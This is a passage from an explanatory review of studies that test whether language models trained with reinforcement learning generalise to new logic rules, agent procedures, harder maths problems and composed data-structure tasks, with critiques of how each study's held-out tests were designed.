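After PROOF-R1 training, the model handled the new rules at least as well as the trained ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its reasoning transfers to rule families it was not trained on. The 28 percentage point improvement in applying new rules correctly is probably too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the gaps of 4 to 5 points between new and trained rules.

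However, the rules were new only to this stage of training. Qwen3-8B's pretraining data probably contained a lot of reasoning about "everyone" and "someone", which is common in mathematics and ordinary argument. The first row of the table supports this, because before any training on ProverQA, the model's steps were valid about as often with the "new" rules as with the others.

The model also didn't have to infer the new rules, because the FOLIO prompt named and defined all seven families. So the test measured whether the model could apply rules that were defined in its prompt and that it had probably used before.

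The final answers changed much less than the steps. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 90.9%, or three more right answers out of 153 (the model attempted each problem three times). Before training, the model already got most answers right, but its proofs often failed the checks. Much of the improvement may therefore be in proof-writing habits that would help with any rule, such as citing the right statements and taking one step at a time.

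Results from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, partly fit this explanation. On FOLIO, PROOF-R1 training nearly doubled the model's rate of correctly applied rules, from 15.0% to 28.5%, but its share of valid steps barely changed, from 69.0% to 69.3%. Answer accuracy rose from 49.7% to 62.8%, so the training improved more than the model's proofs. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate results for trained and new rules for this model.

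The change of dataset affected accuracy more than whether a rule was new. The trained Qwen3-8B correctly applied the rule it named in 94.4% of steps on ProverQA, but in 58.9% of steps with the same familiar rules on FOLIO. FOLIO's human-written problems must therefore differ from ProverQA's in other ways that make proofs harder to write. Comparing only the two datasets would have made the new rules look far more difficult than they were.

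The model could also choose when to use a new rule. The program grouped steps by the rule used, so the rates for the three versions of the model cover different steps. The overall rates imply that only about a fifth of the steps used a new rule. A model could get a high rate by trying these rules only in easy cases, and avoiding them where a proof needed them would not lower its rate. A stronger test would select the problems that require a new rule and report those results separately.

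### Twelve test templates compared with fifteen training templates

When a split withholds a type of problem instead of a rule, researchers have to work out what the withheld type shares with the rest. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) did this for agents, which are models that carry out a task by calling tools. Each of its templates is a fixed procedure. In one, the agent gets a list of numbers, sends the odd ones to one tool and the even ones to another, and adds up the results. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like "tool_a", so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

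They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 examples from 15 short templates. Half of the reward depended on following the procedure, and the rest on the final answer and how close the sequence of calls was to the correct one. The main test had 12 templates, some needing up to 50 calls, compared with at most eight in training.

| How the test templates relate to training | Number of templates | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
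|---|---|---|---|
| Larger version of a training template | 4 | 30.0% | 73.3% |
| Shares parts with training templates | 7 | 4.2% | 49.5% |
| No counterpart in training | 1 | 13.3% | 46.7% |
| All test templates | 12 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

The overall accuracy of 57.2% is a poor measure of transfer. The figures are consistent with 30 test items per template, in which case the only template without a counterpart would make up a twelfth of the test. If the trained model had failed every item from that template, its overall accuracy would still have been 53.3%.

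The group averages also hide differences between templates. One of the seven templates that share parts with training combines nested loops with a choice between tools, and the model still got none of its items right after training, so the other six must have averaged about 58%.

Elkoussy and Perez think their best evidence that the model learned a transferable skill is its improvement on the template with no counterpart in training. In this template, the agent explores a network. It starts at one point, lists the points that branch off, looks up their values, adds up the high ones and continues to a set depth. No training template involved a network, and the two tools used in this one were new.

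This is a larger change than in the other groups, but the network template has a step similar to one in a training template, where the agent calls a tool for every item and then treats some items differently depending on the result. The evidence also comes from a single template, and the scores correspond to a rise from 4 to 14 correct answers out of 30.

Part of the rise could come from the model learning to stop calling tools and give an answer in the right format, which may help on every template, whatever procedures it practised. The average number of tool calls per test item fell from 50.5 before training to 9.1 afterwards, and from 10.5 to 4.9 on the network template. One way to check would be to train a second model on tasks that reward these habits but involve only a single tool call.

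Elkoussy and Perez also ran an "unseen-pattern" test with short versions of two templates that they had kept out of training. Accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. But by their own comparison, both templates are among the seven that share parts with training templates, so "unseen" applies only to the procedure as a whole. In another test they kept the trained procedures and changed only the names of the tools, for example to "verify_checksum", and accuracy rose from 23.1% to 61.5%. Accuracy improved by the same amount in both tests, although one changed the procedure and the other changed only the wording.

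Training also seems to have made the model worse on one training template, which has a fixed nested loop. In smaller tests, Elkoussy and Perez included seven new items from this template, and the model got six right before training and one afterwards. They think the earlier successes came from short runs that happened to pass without carrying out the loop. With only seven items, both the decline and this explanation are hard to check. But the model improved on most other templates, so an average across templates would not have revealed the decline.

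### Larger, combined and unconventional problems

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built 40 generators of mathematical problems and used them to make matched training and test sets. Their tests differ in what is new about the test problems:

- **Exploratory.** The method stays the same but the problem is larger. In training, the model counts the rectangles whose sides lie along the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon. In the test, the shape has 12 sides.
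- **Compositional.** The problem needs two skills that the model practised separately. In training, the model finds the highest common factor of two whole numbers and, in other problems, the roots of a polynomial. In the test, it finds the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- **Transformative.** The problem looks familiar, but the practised method is impractical. In training, the model counts the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, by going through the possible numbers of c's. In the test, it has n − 1 copies of each of three letters and must count the words of length n.

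The last problem has a short solution. With unlimited copies of three letters, there are 3ⁿ words of length n. Only the three words that repeat a single letter throughout use more than n − 1 copies of a letter, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. Going through the cases works for one small n but doesn't lead to a formula.

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems for each kind of test. In the exploratory tests, the model was trained on the two lowest difficulty levels and tested on the third. Dziri (2025), a summary also titled *OMEGA*, reports average gains of 38 percentage points on new problems at the trained levels and 19 points on the harder ones.

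These averages cover very different results. On logic puzzles, accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 points at the trained levels and 53 points at the harder level. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Training on more difficult problems didn't always help the model solve problems beyond the trained levels. After training on common-factor problems at levels 1 to 4, the model still got only 3% right at level 5, the same as before.

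In the compositional tests, the model improved greatly on the separate skills but in almost all cases failed to transfer them to the combined problems. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in integrating skills. But they designed the combined problems so that applying one skill after the other would not be enough. A solver may therefore need an idea that neither skill includes.

Their polynomial example shows how this can happen. The two polynomials are

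x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The greatest common divisor is x² + 1, which has no real roots. The real root of the first polynomial is 1, and those of the second are 2 and −2. A model that looked for shared real roots, using the skill it practised on the training problem, would find none and might answer that the polynomials have no common factor. To get the right answer, it has to know to compare factors instead. A model that is good at combining what it knows could therefore fail this problem because it lacks a piece of algebra.

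In the transformative tests, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings after training. The exception was matrix-rank problems, where the model had done unusually well on the unconventional problems before training but lost that ability afterwards. Sun and colleagues suggest that training can reinforce a fragile habit and reduce exploration.

They also tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini without further training, and accuracy fell towards zero as the problems became more complex. These models and Qwen2.5 are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Even the "unconventional" methods may not be new to a current model. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard technique, and a model that uses it may have learned it in pretraining.

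### Practising single operations or whole tasks

The weak compositional results in *OMEGA* could also be due to how the model was trained. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single operations with training on whole tasks, using problems that involve data structures (ways of organising data, such as lists and trees).

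A single-operation task might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might then ask it to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The model gets a reward only if the final list is right.

He and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on composed tasks, with the same number of training steps. Composed tasks in training had five to ten operations, while those in the test had up to 30. The researchers used three kinds of composed task:

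- In the simplest, the model repeats one operation, such as insertion.
- In the next, it switches between insertion and deletion.
- In the most complex, it works out several branches separately and then merges the results.

Training on single operations often improved performance on single operations but did not reliably help with composed tasks, while training on composed tasks helped with both. The difference was largest for tasks with branches. As these problems grew, the accuracy of the version trained on single operations soon fell to nearly zero. The version trained on composed tasks did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply. He and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on tasks that mix insertion and deletion.

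Improving a model's accuracy on single operations should help it with long tasks if nothing else changes, because fewer errors accumulate. But He and colleagues point out that the operations in a composed task may not resemble those in single-operation training. The prompt for a single-operation task contains the starting list, whereas in a composed task the model has to produce each new list itself and then work from it.

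The comparison has one weakness. A composed task with ten operations gives a model ten times as much practice per example as a single operation, and equal numbers of training steps don't correct for this. But extra practice can't easily explain the results for tasks with branches, because all versions of the model were already close to perfect on the single operations in those tasks.

He and colleagues also changed the structure of the problems. In one test, they varied how lopsided binary search trees were. Each value in such a tree has smaller values to its left and larger ones to its right. Inserting 2, 1 and 3 in that order gives a balanced tree, while inserting 1, 2 and 3 gives a chain that leans to one side. In another test, they varied how readily two points in a graph became connected, which affects the graph's density. Composed-task training still helped under these changes, although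 the size of the benefit depended on how difficult the structure was.

Building a lopsided tree uses the same insertion rule as building a balanced one, so success on these tests is evidence that the model can apply a familiar rule to unfamiliar structures. He et al. separately tested tasks that need skills missing from the reinforcement learning. Like PROOF-R1's new rules, those skills may be familiar from pretraining, which includes a lot of program code for modern models.

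A model that has practised only separate skills may fail on a held-out combination because that practice never required it to carry a result from one step to the next. If it succeeds after practising other combinations, the earlier failure did not reflect a fixed limit. But the test is then less demanding, because only the particular combination is new.

### When a rule is really new

To show that a model can use a rule it was never trained on, researchers have to keep the rule out of both pretraining and later training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue controlled both stages in their experiments with arithmetic stories, but none of the experiments with Qwen models did.

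Researchers could instead invent a rule, but it is hard to invent one that a model can't restate in familiar terms. Suppose a prompt introduces the word "zorp" and states that "P zorp Q" is true unless P and Q are both true. A model can translate "zorp" as "not both" and use logic it already knows. The same applies to any invented word that joins two statements, if the truth of the combined statement depends only on whether each part is true. There are only 16 possible patterns of true and false for such a word, and "and", "or" and "not" can express all of them.

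Success with "zorp" would still show that the model can read a definition and apply it in a proof. To support even that claim, the researcher should use problems that can't be solved without the new rule, and check the proof as well as the answer.

PROOF-R1's results support the more limited conclusion that training on eight rules did not restrict the model to those eight, and that some of what it learned also helped with seven others it could probably already use. Elkoussy and Perez's results support a similar conclusion about procedures, but with less certainty, because only one test template had no counterpart in training.

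That conclusion is still worth testing, because training can reduce the range of problems a model can solve. The model in *OMEGA* became worse at unconventional matrix problems, and the agent may have lost its ability to handle one kind of nested loop. In both cases, the researchers could see this only because they had also tested the model before training. If they had tested only the trained model, it would have seemed never to have had the skill.

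Another comparison would show how much a model loses when training leaves out a rule. Saparov and colleagues made a similar comparison for proof depth. A researcher could train one model on ProverQA's eight rules and another on those rules plus the seven quantifier families, using the same number of examples for each. If both did equally well on FOLIO, leaving out the seven families would have made no difference, most likely because the model already knew them. If the second model did much better, the first still had something to learn about those rules, and its successes with them would be stronger evidence of generalisation.
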